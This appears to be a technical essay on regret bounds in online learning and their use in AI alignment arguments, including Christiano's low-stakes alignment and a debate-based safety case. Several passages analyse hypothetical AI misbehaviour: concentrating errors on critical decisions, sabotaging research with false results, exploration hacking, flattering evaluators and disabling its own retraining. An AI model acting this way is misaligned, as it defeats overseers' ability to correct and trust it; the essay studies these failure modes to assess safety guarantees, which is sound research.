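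The inequality fails even for tiny networks. A network with one input, one hidden neuron and no activation function outputs *w*₁*w*₂*x*. If the input and the correct output are always 1, the squared loss is (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)². When both weights start at zero, the gradient is zero, so SGD never changes them and the loss is 1 in every round. Setting both weights to 1 would give zero loss. The regret after *T* rounds is therefore *T*, although the sum in the proof is zero. Random starting weights avoid this problem, but the proof can't rule out others.

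Regret can be low even if the inequality doesn't hold everywhere. It is enough that the total regret is at most some constant times the sum of *g*_t·(*w*_t − *u*) for a good comparator *u*, along the path that training takes. Christiano's claim can be read as a guess about such paths.

*Low stakes alignment* also weakens the comparator, asking SGD to compete only with the "best learnable model", and it calls the argument for this bound heuristic. The weaker claim is more plausible, but it would be nearly empty if "learnable" meant whatever SGD finds on the same sequence, because SGD would then be compared with its own result. A real test needs a comparator that doesn't depend on the run being tested, such as a new copy of the network with fresh starting weights.

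### The training loss as measured regret

Language model pretraining usually uses most of the text only once, and the training program computes the loss on each batch before it updates the weights. The sum of these losses is therefore the total loss of an online learner. Subtracting the comparator's loss on the same text gives the regret.

The cumulative log loss is also the length of a message that conveys the labels through a scheme called prequential coding. The sender and receiver start with the same inputs, untrained network and random seed. For each input, the sender encodes the correct label in about log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to that label. Both then train on the label before moving to the next input. The sender never transmits the weights, because the receiver's training reproduces them.

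In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) measured how many bits it took to encode a sequence of labels using image classifiers, which they retrained at certain points in the sequence. The MNIST labels took 4.10 kilobits, or 2.1% of what uniform guessing would need, and the CIFAR10 labels took 45.3 kilobits, or 27%.

Log loss is never negative, so the regret against any comparator is at most the learner's total loss. On MNIST, the regret was therefore at most 4,100 bits, even against the best possible setting of the weights. The halving bound for a network with a million 16-bit weights is 16 million mistakes.

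The message length also limits the number of mistakes. Whenever the network's most probable label is wrong, the correct label has a probability of at most 1/2, so encoding it takes at least one bit. A learner that always chose the most probable label would therefore have made at most 4,100 mistakes on the 60,000 MNIST digits. For CIFAR10, the same calculation gives a limit of 45,300 mistakes on 50,000 photos, which is no better than guessing.

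These results are for particular data, and other labels would give different ones. With random labels, every learner's expected log loss on CIFAR10 is at least 166 kilobits. Zhang and colleagues showed experimentally that some settings of the weights fit such labels almost perfectly, so the regret against those settings is nearly 166 kilobits.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the message length depends on the learning algorithm but includes no penalty for the complexity of the model. Strictly, the receiver also needs the training program. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) therefore adds the length of a description of the method, including the architecture, the starting weights and the optimizer settings. The size of the source code and its libraries is an upper limit on this added length. Ten megabytes of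 code is 80 million bits, compared with 128 billion bits for 8 billion 16-bit weights. The added length also covers choices made in hindsight, so someone who tries 1,000 settings and reports the best should add 10 bits to identify it.

Blier and Ollivier argued informally that the message contains a description of the trained network, since the receiver ends up with a copy. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a formal version of this, in which the regret of prequential coding is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. The code for the weights is based on how likely the training algorithm is to produce them on the given inputs. So if SGD learns with little regret, the resulting network must have a short description in this code. This provides part of the explanation that compression bounds lacked, but it does not explain why the regret is low.

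### How fast the regret grows

Loss curves often follow a power law. Suppose the loss after *t* tokens exceeds its eventual level by *c*·*t*^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. The total excess over *T* tokens is then about *c*·*T*^(1−α)/(1−α). This total grows at the convex theorem's √*T* rate when α = 1/2, and faster when α is smaller.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained language models on different amounts of text and estimated that the excess loss per token falls like *T*^−0.28. The total excess would then grow like *T*^0.72, so ten times as much text would multiply it by 5.2, compared with 3.2 under a √*T* bound. The excess per token still shrinks towards zero, which is the main condition for Christiano's claim, but the √*T* rate for convex problems looks too optimistic.

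For 15 trillion tokens, their formula gives an average excess of about 0.17 bits per token. Epoch AI, a research institute, later refitted the formula and got an exponent of about 0.37, which lowers the excess to 0.07 bits. The bound for a Bayesian average over all settings of 8 billion weights was 0.0085 bits. The comparison is rough because the formulas describe the final loss of runs of different lengths, not the loss during a single run. Even so, SGD seems to learn much more slowly than the ideal Bayesian learner, which nobody can run.

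Practitioners shuffle the data before pretraining, so each batch resembles a random draw from one fixed source. A falling loss in these curves is therefore evidence only about independent samples, not adversarial sequences.

A better test would present the same examples in a harder order. The total loss of a fixed comparator doesn't depend on the order, so any increase in the learner's loss increases its regret. Suppose the data alternate between two tasks in blocks of 1,000 examples, and one network could do both. If SGD forgets each task while it learns the other, and incurs 50 units of extra loss after every switch, its regret stays at 0.05 per example. The convex theorem rules this out for a suitable step size, because a fixed extra loss in every block would make regret grow linearly in *T*, faster than the √*T* bound. Networks do forget in this way, which researchers call catastrophic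 forgetting.

### Learning-rate schedules that match convex theory

Convex theory does predict one aspect of network training surprisingly well. Practitioners vary the step size, or learning rate, on a schedule during training. The cosine schedule lowers it along a cosine curve. The warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule keeps it constant for most of the run, then lowers it to zero in a final cooldown. With WSD, the loss falls suddenly once the cooldown begins.

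In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found the same drop in a worst-case bound for SGD on convex losses. They used a bound on the loss of the last weights, from earlier work by Aaron Defazio and colleagues, whereas many convex bounds limit the loss of the best or average weights during a run. With a constant learning rate, the bound they used is *DG*/√*T* times a factor that grows like √(ln *T*), and the cooldown removes the logarithm. For 100,000 steps, their formulas give roughly 2.7·*DG*/√*T* with a cooldown over the last fifth of the steps and 3.6·*DG*/√*T* with a constant rate.

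The bound has almost the same shape as the loss curves of a Llama-type language model with 210 million weights. It also implies that the best learning rate falls as 1/√*T* with the length *T* of the run, and that it is about twice as high for the cosine schedule as for WSD. Earlier experiments had found both patterns. Schaipp and colleagues then used the bound to choose schedules for continuing the training of models with 124 million and 210 million weights, and got noticeably better results than with an unchanged learning rate.

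The curves agree in shape but not in height, since Schaipp and colleagues set *D* and *G* to 1 in their simulations. The agreement also depends on the choice of bound, as a standard bound on the best weights so far doesn't resemble real loss curves. The sudden drop is clearly visible only if the gradients do not shrink to zero. The theorem is about plain SGD, whereas the experiments used AdamW, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight. Other researchers explain the drop by the shape of the loss landscape, which they compare to a river valley.

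Still, the match suggests that the convexity inequality may roughly hold along the paths that training takes, even though it is false for networks in general. That would support Christiano's claim for shuffled data. It would not support the claim when an opponent chooses the data, because "worst-case" here refers to the worst convex function, and the examples are still drawn at random from one source.

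### Networks that stop adapting

The evidence is less favourable when the tasks keep changing. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell apart two randomly chosen classes of ImageNet photos, with 600 training photos per class. In results the team first released in 2023, accuracy on new photos fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a linear network achieves, even though the later tasks were no harder.

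They call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting because the network gets worse at new tasks, not just old ones. In another experiment, they trained a network on the CIFAR-100 photos, adding the 100 classes five at a time. By the end, it was about five percentage points less accurate than a new network trained on the same photos.

The convex theorem rules out such a decline. Its proof depends on the past only through the current distance to the comparator. Counting regret from a later round changes only *D*, so as long as the weights stay within a limited region, the guarantee is as good for the thousandth task as for the first. In Dohare and colleagues' networks, many hidden neurons stopped responding to any input. A ReLU neuron that always outputs zero has a gradient of zero, so SGD cannot make it respond again, much as it couldn't move the two zero weights in the example above.

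These results count against the practical version of the claim, that a network will adapt if people keep training it on new data. The natural comparison for that version is with a newly initialized network, and the older network falls further behind it as the tasks go by. The results don't refute a bound against the best fixed network, since no single network has to do well on all 2,000 tasks.

Loss of plasticity is at least partly curable. Dohare and colleagues kept accuracy high over thousands of tasks by continually resetting a small fraction of the least useful neurons. Clare Lyle and colleagues found in 2024 that loss of plasticity has several independent causes, and that combining weight decay with layer normalization (which rescales the activity in each layer) is very effective against it. Training a new network from scratch also works, but is very expensive for a large language model.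 These experiments used much smaller networks than current language models, and it is unclear how quickly the largest models would lose plasticity.

### Language models as players in repeated games

A language model can also adapt to earlier rounds described in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Chanwoo Park and colleagues measured the regret of this kind of learning in 2024. In each round, GPT-4 and other models chose among a few actions and then received the loss that each action would have given. In many of the games, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, as it does for Hedge.

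The models failed on some simple sequences designed to make a player do badly by always picking the action with the lowest total loss so far. Suppose action A has a loss of 0.5 in the first round and B has a loss of 0. After that, B has a loss of 1 in even rounds and A has a loss of 1 in odd rounds, while the other action has a loss of 0. The action with the lowest total loss so far is then always the one about to have a loss of 1. A player who always picks it loses about *T* over *T* rounds, whereas sticking to either action would have lost about *T*/2. Hedge avoids this by choosing at random when the totals are close.

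In the same year, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues studied a harder game in which the model is told only the result of the action it chose. Of the combinations of models and prompts they tried, only GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning and a ready-made summary of past results explored well enough. All these models are now several generations old, so the failures may not carry over to current ones. The successes are also weak evidence because the games were short, and after 25 rounds a regret of √*T* equals a regret of *T*/5.

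### Learning from rewards after pretraining

After pretraining, developers often train a language model further with rewards. The model generates an answer, and a program or a person judges it. This feedback doesn't include the correct answer, so it contains less information than the learner receives in the online game.

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) calculate how much this matters in a simplified model. They train only the network's last layer, so the log loss is convex in the trained weights. Each prompt has one correct answer of *N* tokens, with *k* options for each token. They assume that some setting of the last layer scores every correct token above the alternatives by a margin γ when the earlier tokens are correct.

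If the learner sees the whole correct answer after each attempt, SGD with a suitable adaptive step size makes at most about 1/γ² mistakes on average, up to logarithmic factors, even on adversarial data. This bound matches the perceptron's and hardly depends on the length of the answer. However, this worst-case guarantee applies only to training one layer on top of fixed features.

If the only feedback is whether the complete answer was right, the best possible mistake bound is about *k*^*N*/γ², where *k* is the number of options per token, *N* is the number of tokens in the answer and γ is the margin. An untrained learner's guess is correct with probability 1/*k*^*N*, and in the method analyzed the weights change only after a correct answer. With two options per token, 20 tokens and a margin of 0.1, the factor *k*^*N* raises the bound from 100 mistakes to about 105 million, ignoring logarithms.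 Real models have tens of thousands of options per token, which makes *k*^*N* far larger.

Pretraining makes the problem easier for some prompts. If the base model (the model before this training) gives the correct answer with probability α, about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² judged answers are enough to reduce the error to ε on such prompts. With α and ε both at 1% and the same margin, that is 20,000 answers. But if the base model does little better than random guessing on a prompt, the number can again be exponential in *N*. In the worst case, therefore, no method that uses only final rewards can improve much on the average error of a base model trained with SGD.

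The barrier disappears if the learner can check each token as it writes, and the number of checks then grows only in proportion to *N*. In a simulation by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, success on prompts where the base model had almost no chance stayed at zero when training rewarded only the final output, but improved when it rewarded each token. So a regret bound for post-training may depend more on the feedback and the base model than on SGD.

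Existing theory gives more favorable regret bounds for learning from human preferences. In each round of the usual procedure, the model writes a few responses to a prompt and a person picks the best. The developers fit a reward model to all the choices so far, and this model assigns a score *R* to each response. They then multiply the original model's probability of each response by e^(η*R*), where η now controls how strongly the scores count, and rescale the results to sum to 1. Earlier papers showed that the regret of this procedure grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds.

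In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) argues that even this makes the procedure look worse than it is. The usual criterion, KL-regularized regret, evaluates the model's random choice among responses. Kang instead counts only whether the response with the highest estimated score is truly the best, and calls this temperature-zero regret. He proves that total regret by this measure stays below a constant however long the procedure runs.

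The proof assumes that the best response to every prompt beats all others by at least a fixed amount. A reward model is then either accurate enough to cause no regret or wrong by at least some minimum. As data accumulate, the probability of an error that large falls exponentially, so the total expected regret is finite.

Suppose a prompt has two responses whose true scores differ by 1, the original model gives them equal probability, and η is 1. The ideal policy under the usual criterion chooses the better response 73% of the time. If the estimated difference is 0.9, the trained model chooses it 71% of the time. That error adds a little KL-regularized regret but no temperature-zero regret. Kang attributes the logarithmic growth entirely to randomization, which is slightly misleading, because a model that randomizes exactly like the ideal policy has no regret under either criterion. Regret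 keeps growing because the remaining error in the scores shifts the probabilities even after the ranking is right. Users of a model that samples its responses would still see the worse response more than a quarter of the time.

Kang's theorem assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one distribution and that the procedure finds the best-fitting reward model exactly, so it does not cover a hostile user or SGD. The constant can also be very large. If scores lie between −1 and 1, η is 1 and the person compares two responses at a time, the bound on total regret is at least 2.8 million times the largest possible loss in one round. Dividing by the square of another quantity, which is typically well below 1, then makes the bound larger still. The bound is therefore uninformative for a project that collects one million comparisons.

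## Alignment arguments where single errors are cheap

A regret bound limits a learner's average loss, so it is most useful where no single decision matters much. In 2021 Paul Christiano based an alignment argument on this observation. Roughly, an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what the people in charge of it want. Christiano argued that if no single decision matters much and people keep retraining the system on the decisions it faces, the main remaining problem is to find a training objective that rewards what they want.

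He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. This rules out systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. In a low-stakes situation, a change in the inputs does little harm. The system may handle a new kind of request badly at first, but people then retrain it on such requests, and by assumption the errors in the meantime matter little.

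### From lost utility to regret

In each step *t*, the system receives an input and produces an output *y*. Christiano defines *U*[*t*](*y*) as the expected utility if the system outputs *y* now and behaves in an aligned way from then on. The maximum stake ρ is the largest possible difference in *U*[*t*] between two outputs, which is the most expected utility that one decision can lose. With a delay of *k*, people can train the system on all data up to step *t* before it makes decision *t* + *k*. The goal is for the system's total utility over *T* decisions to be within O(ρ*k*√*T*) of an aligned system's, where the O omits constant factors.

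Suppose a project is worth 100 units if the system behaves well throughout. The system's first output is poor, so the project would be worth only 98 even if the system behaved perfectly from then on. The second output is as good as an aligned one, so the value stays at 98. The third lowers it to 97. The total loss of 3 units is the sum of the losses at each step, 2 + 0 + 1.

This works for any number of steps. If *y*\* is the aligned output, then *U*[*t*+1](*y*\*[*t*+1]) = *U*[*t*](*y*[*t*]), because both sides describe a system that has output *y*[*t*] and is aligned from then on. So when we sum the differences *U*[*t*](*y*\*[*t*]) − *U*[*t*](*y*[*t*]) over all steps, everything cancels except the first and last terms, which are the utility of a system aligned from the start and the utility people actually end up with. The utility lost is therefore exactly the regret of an online learner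 whose loss in each round is −*U*[*t*].

The definition also handles decisions that depend on each other. In the 2018 discussion of his research agenda, Christiano considered a system that must get three things right to win a prize and currently gets all three wrong. Correcting only one would not win the prize, so training on actual results could get stuck. *U*[*t*] is defined as if the later steps will go well, so the first error counts as losing the whole prize, which gives SGD a training signal to correct it.

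If people could compute *U*[*t*], they could run SGD on an unbiased estimate of it. With a convex loss and a fixed aligned comparator, SGD would reach the goal. Christiano admits that neither condition holds. A neural network's loss isn't convex, and the comparator changes as the current model does, because it is an aligned model of equal capability. People also can't compute *U*[*t*] exactly, because some consequences take years to appear. He therefore aims only to do as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what people know at the time.

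### Is the best learnable model good enough?

On the first gap, Christiano replies that what matters is regret against the best learnable model. He wants aligned systems to compete with unaligned ones trained by the same methods, and if SGD can't find the best weights, both are held back. Anyone proposing an alignment method must in any case explain why the aligned model isn't much harder to find than the unaligned one, and he thinks this explanation would supply most of what the regret bound needs.

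For the moving comparator, he expects similar methods to give bounds against the best modified version of the current model. He would also accept a bound against the single most capable aligned model at the end of training, though he thinks it would be harder to get.

A reader of the 2021 post objected that the best learnable model may be the wrong standard. If that model loses 0.2 units per decision and the human staff it replaces lose 0.1, a system that matches it has zero regret but still makes things worse. The right comparison is then with whatever people would use instead of the AI system.

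*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the aligned model is easy to find. It draws on singular learning theory, in which a Bayesian learner trades fit against complexity by roughly favouring the model with the lowest value of *nL* + λ ln *n*, where *n* is the number of examples, *L* is the average loss and λ measures complexity. Suppose the aligned model's loss is 0.001 lower than a cruder model's, but its λ is higher by 100. The learner then favours the cruder model for about the first 1.4 million examples. The paper extends this to SGD only by analogy. It suggests that acquiring resources could be one such crude policy, because it helps in many environments and may be simpler to represent than many tailored policies.

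Regret would barely reflect this problem, because the cruder model fits the training signal almost as well as the aligned model does, and its regret is only 0.001 per example. With a perfect objective, such a small difference would mean almost no harm, but the danger here is behaviour that the training signal doesn't penalize.

### How many decisions the bound needs

Let ρ be 1 and *k* be 1,000, and ignore constants. After a million decisions, the bound on total loss, ρ*k*√*T*, is a million units, or one unit per decision. This is vacuous because no decision can lose more than one unit. After ten billion decisions, the bound falls to 0.01 units per decision, but the total loss it allows has grown to 100 million units. Christiano therefore calls the bound meaningful only if ρ*k*, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake.

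For convex losses, known theorems give a better rate. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes a simple method for a fixed delay of 1,000 rounds. It runs 1,001 copies of a learner in rotation, so that each copy receives its feedback before its next turn. Over a million rounds, each copy plays about 1,000 times and has regret of about √1,000, or 32. Total regret is about 32,000, or 0.03 per decision. Over ten billion rounds, regret per decision falls to about 0.0003.

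With a fixed delay, no learner can do better in the worst case, even if it sees the full loss function afterwards. An opponent can divide the rounds into blocks of 1,001 and change the loss function only between blocks. The learner gets no feedback on a block until the block is over, so a million small decisions amount to about 1,000 large ones. If the losses are independent random draws, Joulani and colleagues show that the delay adds a term to the regret rather than multiplying it.

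Running 1,001 copies of a large network would be very expensive. But *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and Zhang, 2025) cites a 2009 result by John Langford and colleagues that gives the same √(*kT*) rate for ordinary gradient descent with late gradients. Christiano's formula therefore gives a worse bound for delayed feedback than the convex theory requires. Nobody has proved either rate for deep networks.

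### Failing only on the important decisions

In an undated essay, *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano prefers online guarantees for safety arguments because they still hold when conditions change after training. But he describes how a predictor could satisfy an online guarantee and still be useless. Suppose the comparator is a human forecaster, and most of the predictions concern trivial details. The predictor gains a point whenever it gets a detail right that the human would miss, and loses a point by giving a completely wrong answer on every important prediction. If it gains 50,000 points over a million predictions, it can fail on all 1,000 important ones and still have a far better total than the human.

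Christiano's remedy is to compare the predictor with modified versions of itself, such as a person who consults it but uses ordinary judgment on important decisions. That person would keep the predictor's good answers on trivial details and avoid the 1,000 failures, so the predictor's regret would be 1,000. Christiano calls the approach unsatisfying.

A regret bound of √*T* over a million rounds is 1,000, so even with this demanding comparator, the predictor could fail on every one of 1,000 important decisions. The developers could instead apply a bound to those decisions alone, which would allow about 32 failures, but they would have to recognize the important decisions in time.

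The 2021 argument avoids part of this problem by measuring losses in utility, which gives important decisions more weight. It also goes beyond the standard theorems by comparing the predictor with an aligned model that is always as capable as the predictor. This moving comparator removes the loophole, because the predictor earns points only by doing better than the comparator and can't do better than an equally capable model by much.

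### A mistake bound for learning what people want

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) proves a limit on mistakes about human preferences for a learner much simpler than a deep network. The learner carries out a series of tasks for one person. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's goals from their behaviour.

The reward in each task has two parts. The agent knows the task-specific part, such as credit for completing a parallel parking manoeuvre. It doesn't know the other part, θ\*, which is the same in every task and covers general principles such as courtesy to other drivers. An agent that considered only the known part might park well but box in the neighbouring cars.

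An opponent may choose the tasks. For each task, the agent proposes a policy, a rule for how to act in every state. If the policy's value is within ε of the best possible, the person is satisfied and gives no further feedback. Otherwise the policy counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best one.

The theorem assumes that reward is linear. Each policy has a list *x* of *d* numbers, such as the share of time it spends in each state, and its value is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights θ\* are unknown but lie between −1 and 1. The agent keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball in *d* dimensions) of possible weights and acts as if the weights at its center were correct.

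A mistake shows that the demonstrated policy beats the agent's by more than ε under the true weights, θ\*. The agent's policy was at least as good under the weights at the center of the current ellipsoid. Subtracting one comparison from the other cancels the known part of the reward and leaves a flat cut through the center, with θ\* on one side. The agent discards the other side and encloses the rest in the smallest ellipsoid that contains it. Each cut shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(*d*+1))). A small region around θ\* always survives, so the volume can't shrink forever.

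The agent therefore makes at most 2*d*(*d* + 1) ln(4√*d*/ε) mistakes, however many tasks there are. With ε = 0.1, that is about 1,065 mistakes for ten features and about 14 million for 1,000. Amin and colleagues also prove that an opponent can force on the order of *d* log(1/ε) mistakes. This lower bound grows much more slowly with *d*, so the true worst case for many features may be far below the upper bound.

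When the agent chooses the tasks itself, it needs only on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations. Each demonstration covers every state, so the agent can search for all the unknown rewards in parallel by repeated halving. About ten demonstrations are enough to determine every reward to within 0.001. An agent that must take tasks as they come may never learn θ\*, because it learns nothing new from familiar tasks. It can work for years without a mistake and then make hundreds when the tasks change.

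The guarantee depends on every cut keeping θ\*. If a neural network learns the features while the agent works, the lists *x* and the meaning of the weights change. A cut based on the old features may have discarded the weights that are correct for the new ones, in which case the proof no longer limits the number of mistakes. If the whole network were treated as the hypothesis class, the mistake bounds for networks would apply again, with their margins and exponential factors.

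Freezing the features would make the theorem apply again if the person's reward were linear in them. With 4,096 features, a plausible width for a layer of a language model, the bound is about 263 million mistakes. The proof still works if the linear model is slightly wrong. If the model's value for every policy is within 0.02 of the true value and ε is 0.1, a mistake still implies a difference in value of more than 0.06 under the model, so the cut keeps the right weights. For ten features, the bound rises only from about 1,065 mistakes to 1,180. But the model must be this accurate for every policy that comes up, including those in tasks an opponent chooses.

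### Guarantees with an error rate

In May 2025, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a research agenda that uses average-case guarantees in a broader kind of argument. The agenda relies on what the team calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will produce a system with some desired property given enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. When these proofs come from learning theory, they usually guarantee success with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate.

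The team wants such a proof to be one part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The other parts would include tests of the model's behaviour and studies of its internals. The team says it is still far from being able to make such a case, and notes that learning theory shows convergence to a near-optimum only for convex problems.

It also warns that a capable model could choose where it fails, whereas standard theory treats failures as random. Suppose a model answers a million questions, ten of them critical, with an error rate of at most 0.1%. If the errors are random, the chance that any critical answer is wrong is about 1%. A model that picks its errors to do damage can get all ten wrong with an error rate of only 0.001%. The predictor in Christiano's essay uses another form of this strategy.

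### Debate and continued training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the same institute, shows how the low-stakes argument would apply to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The paper focuses on the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

The agent works in an offline data center, for example for 12 hours at a time. It then sends out a document, such as a research paper, and the developers reset the data center. They train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides which one earns the reward. The judge here is a model that simulates human judgment. The developers hope that answering honestly is the winning strategy.

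The sketch depends on four claims. Training must have taught the system to play the debate game well. Good play must imply that at most a fraction ε′ of its answers are wrong. The error rate must stay below a slightly higher level, ε, during use. And errors at that rate must be unable to cause an unacceptable outcome.

Continued online training supports the third claim. Debates assess every answer and action while the agent is in use, and the developers retrain it every *k* steps with the same reward. This retraining keeps pushing the agent towards honesty, even if new kinds of questions make it less honest or it behaved well in training only to appear aligned.

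Buhl and colleagues give the resulting regret bound as O(ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*), where *T* is the number of decisions. The first term is Christiano's. The second reflects the errors that remain even when the agent plays the debate game well, and its contribution per decision doesn't shrink as *T* grows. With ρ = 1, *k* = 1,000 and ε′ = 1%, the bound per decision is 0.02 after ten billion decisions, half of it from each term. After a trillion decisions it is 0.011, and it never falls below 0.01.

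The fourth claim rests on the assumption that every error is as harmful as possible. Sabotage would still require a minimum number of bad actions, *Z*, and the developers must show that the agent can't take that many in one run. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and *Z* is 50. The agent then makes an average of 10 errors per run. If errors are independent, the chance of at least 50 in one run is less than one in a billion billion. But the average would be the same if the agent made no errors in four runs and 50 in the fifth. The developers therefore need a limit on errors within each run, or evidence that the agent can't concentrate its errors.

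The developers also check the finished paper with several debates and use it only if it passes all of them. If each debate independently misses a false claim 10% of the time, three debates will all miss it 0.1% of the time. Extra debates help little if the claim exploits a weakness that they all share.

Buhl and colleagues describe their argument as "not strong with current techniques." One large gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Its measured performance could then stop improving even though much better play is possible. They also lack a proof that SGD reaches the required equilibrium. They note that their intended debate rules work only for questions where small errors in the debaters' probabilities don't change the result.

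*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally, including work at UK AISI. In safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Alignment researchers, according to the paper, mostly try to justify a finished system at release. The debate sketch partly escapes this criticism because it makes retraining part of the safety case. However, its estimate of *Z* could become outdated, since continued training may make the agent more capable and allow it to do the same damage with fewer actions. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

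### Errors that the feedback misses

Regret bounds limit the loss that the learner receives as feedback. In their protocol, Amin and colleagues count a bad action as a mistake only if the person notices it. They defend this choice by saying that a flaw the person can't see arguably isn't a mistake. That may be reasonable for making coffee, but it isn't for research that no human can fully check.

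Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in human judgment to average out over training, but systematic errors do not. If judges reliably prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, a model trained by SGD with low regret will learn to give it, and more training makes the problem worse.

Christiano says the low-stakes setting could still be very dangerous. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still ruin it gradually if people can't understand what each step does. A low ρ makes mistakes tolerable only if people can eventually recognize them.

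Some feedback will also come very late. Suppose people can judge one decision in every thousand only at the end of the run. For convex losses, the bound that Qiu and colleagues cite is on the order of √(*T* + *D*), where *T* is the number of decisions and *D* is the sum of all the delays. The late judgments make *D* about *T*²/2,000, so the bound stays at about 0.02 per decision however long the run is. If those decisions matter more than the others, the average greatly understates the problem.

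### Harm that outpaces retraining

The delay *k* is measured in decisions rather than hours, so it grows with the number of copies in use. If 10,000 copies of a model each make one decision per second and retraining takes 12 hours, *k* is 432 million. With ρ = 1, Christiano's bound stays vacuous for about 590,000 years. With the better rate for convex losses, the bound falls below one unit per decision after 12 hours but takes about 14 years to reach 0.01. Retraining more often helps only if people can judge the new decisions quickly enough.

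A good record doesn't reduce the risk either. In the 2018 discussion, a reader pointed out that if a model's regret so far is 1,000 below the proven limit, it can get the next 1,000 answers wrong without violating the bound. These errors could happen at any time after release, when human feedback might be far too slow to keep up with the AI system. Christiano agreed that the model would then need more feedback, as any machine learning system would. He hoped to reduce the need for human input by breaking questions into very simple ones.

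He wanted to use the bound only for average performance. His main example was a model that repeatedly searches for inputs on which another model behaves badly. If 10% of the searches fail, people lose only those tests and can run more. With 1,000 units of unused regret, 1,001 tests guarantee at least one good result, provided the comparator would pass them all. This works when people can repeat the tests before anything depends on the answer.

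### A model that affects its own correction

The theorem on delayed feedback by Joulani and colleagues assumes that the delays don't depend on the learner's predictions. A capable model might violate this assumption without planning to. If persuasive wrong answers take longer to expose than unconvincing ones, the model's output determines how late the correction arrives, and the theorem no longer applies.

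A model may also influence the evaluator who judges it. *Online guarantees and AI control* distinguishes two guarantees for this case. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8, while flattery puts the evaluator in such a good mood that any answer would score 0.9. The first guarantee compares the scores that different answers would get in the evaluator's actual state of mind, so flattery has no advantage over honesty. The second also counts the effect that an alternative agent's actions would have had on the evaluator. An honest agent then has a regret of 0.1 per round relative to one that flatters, so low regret requires flattery. Christiano considers the first guarantee more useful for control. It doesn't require manipulation, although it doesn't prevent it.

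The most serious case is a model that disables its own retraining. Christiano's informal definition of low stakes excludes this, but ρ does not. *U*[*t*] is calculated as if the system were aligned from the next step on, and an aligned system could turn retraining back on, so the utility loss from disabling it can be very small. The sum of utility losses is still correct, because each later step in which the system fails to restore retraining adds its own loss. But SGD is no longer running, so nothing limits that sum.

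## Alignment arguments where one error can be irreversible

When a single error can do permanent harm, a low average loss is not enough. A regret bound of √*T* over a million decisions permits a thousand errors. If each independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 23,000. Longer runs make this worse, because the number of errors the bound permits keeps growing even as the error rate falls.

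Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore aim for subconstant regret. This means that the total regret over a run, not just the average per round, goes to zero as the number of rounds *T* grows. If the comparator is perfectly safe, the total chance of a catastrophe also goes to zero. Here *T* is the planned length of the run, which the agent knows from the start. Accumulated risk can't fall during a run, but in a longer run the agent can take so much less risk in each round that the total is lower.

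### Multiplying payoffs

In one model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. If the payoff is 0.999 in each of a thousand rounds, the average is also 0.999, but the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout is only about 0.37.

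The agent never sees its payoffs, because in reality people find out only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from a mentor with a fixed policy, such as a human doctor who supervises an AI doctor. When the agent asks for help, the mentor chooses the action for that round and the agent remembers it. Regret is the product of the mentor's payoffs minus the product of the agent's payoffs on the same inputs. The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help must also go to zero, since an agent that always asks has no regret but saves the mentor no work.

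The mentor's answers are useful only if they carry over to similar inputs, an assumption Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Under this assumption, if the agent faces input *x* and copies what the mentor did for another input *x*′, its payoff differs from the payoff of the mentor's action at *x* by at most *L* times the distance between *x* and *x*′, where *L* is a constant. For example, a dose that a doctor chose for a 70 kg patient should be almost as safe for a 71 kg patient.

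Without such an assumption, any departure from the mentor's policy could be fatal, so the agent would have to predict the mentor perfectly. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general, even with smoothed inputs and a policy class of finite VC dimension.

### Too few questions make a catastrophe almost certain

Local generalization is not enough either. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than *T*, the worst-case regret of any algorithm goes to 1, the largest possible value. In their construction, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. The result holds even if the inputs are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

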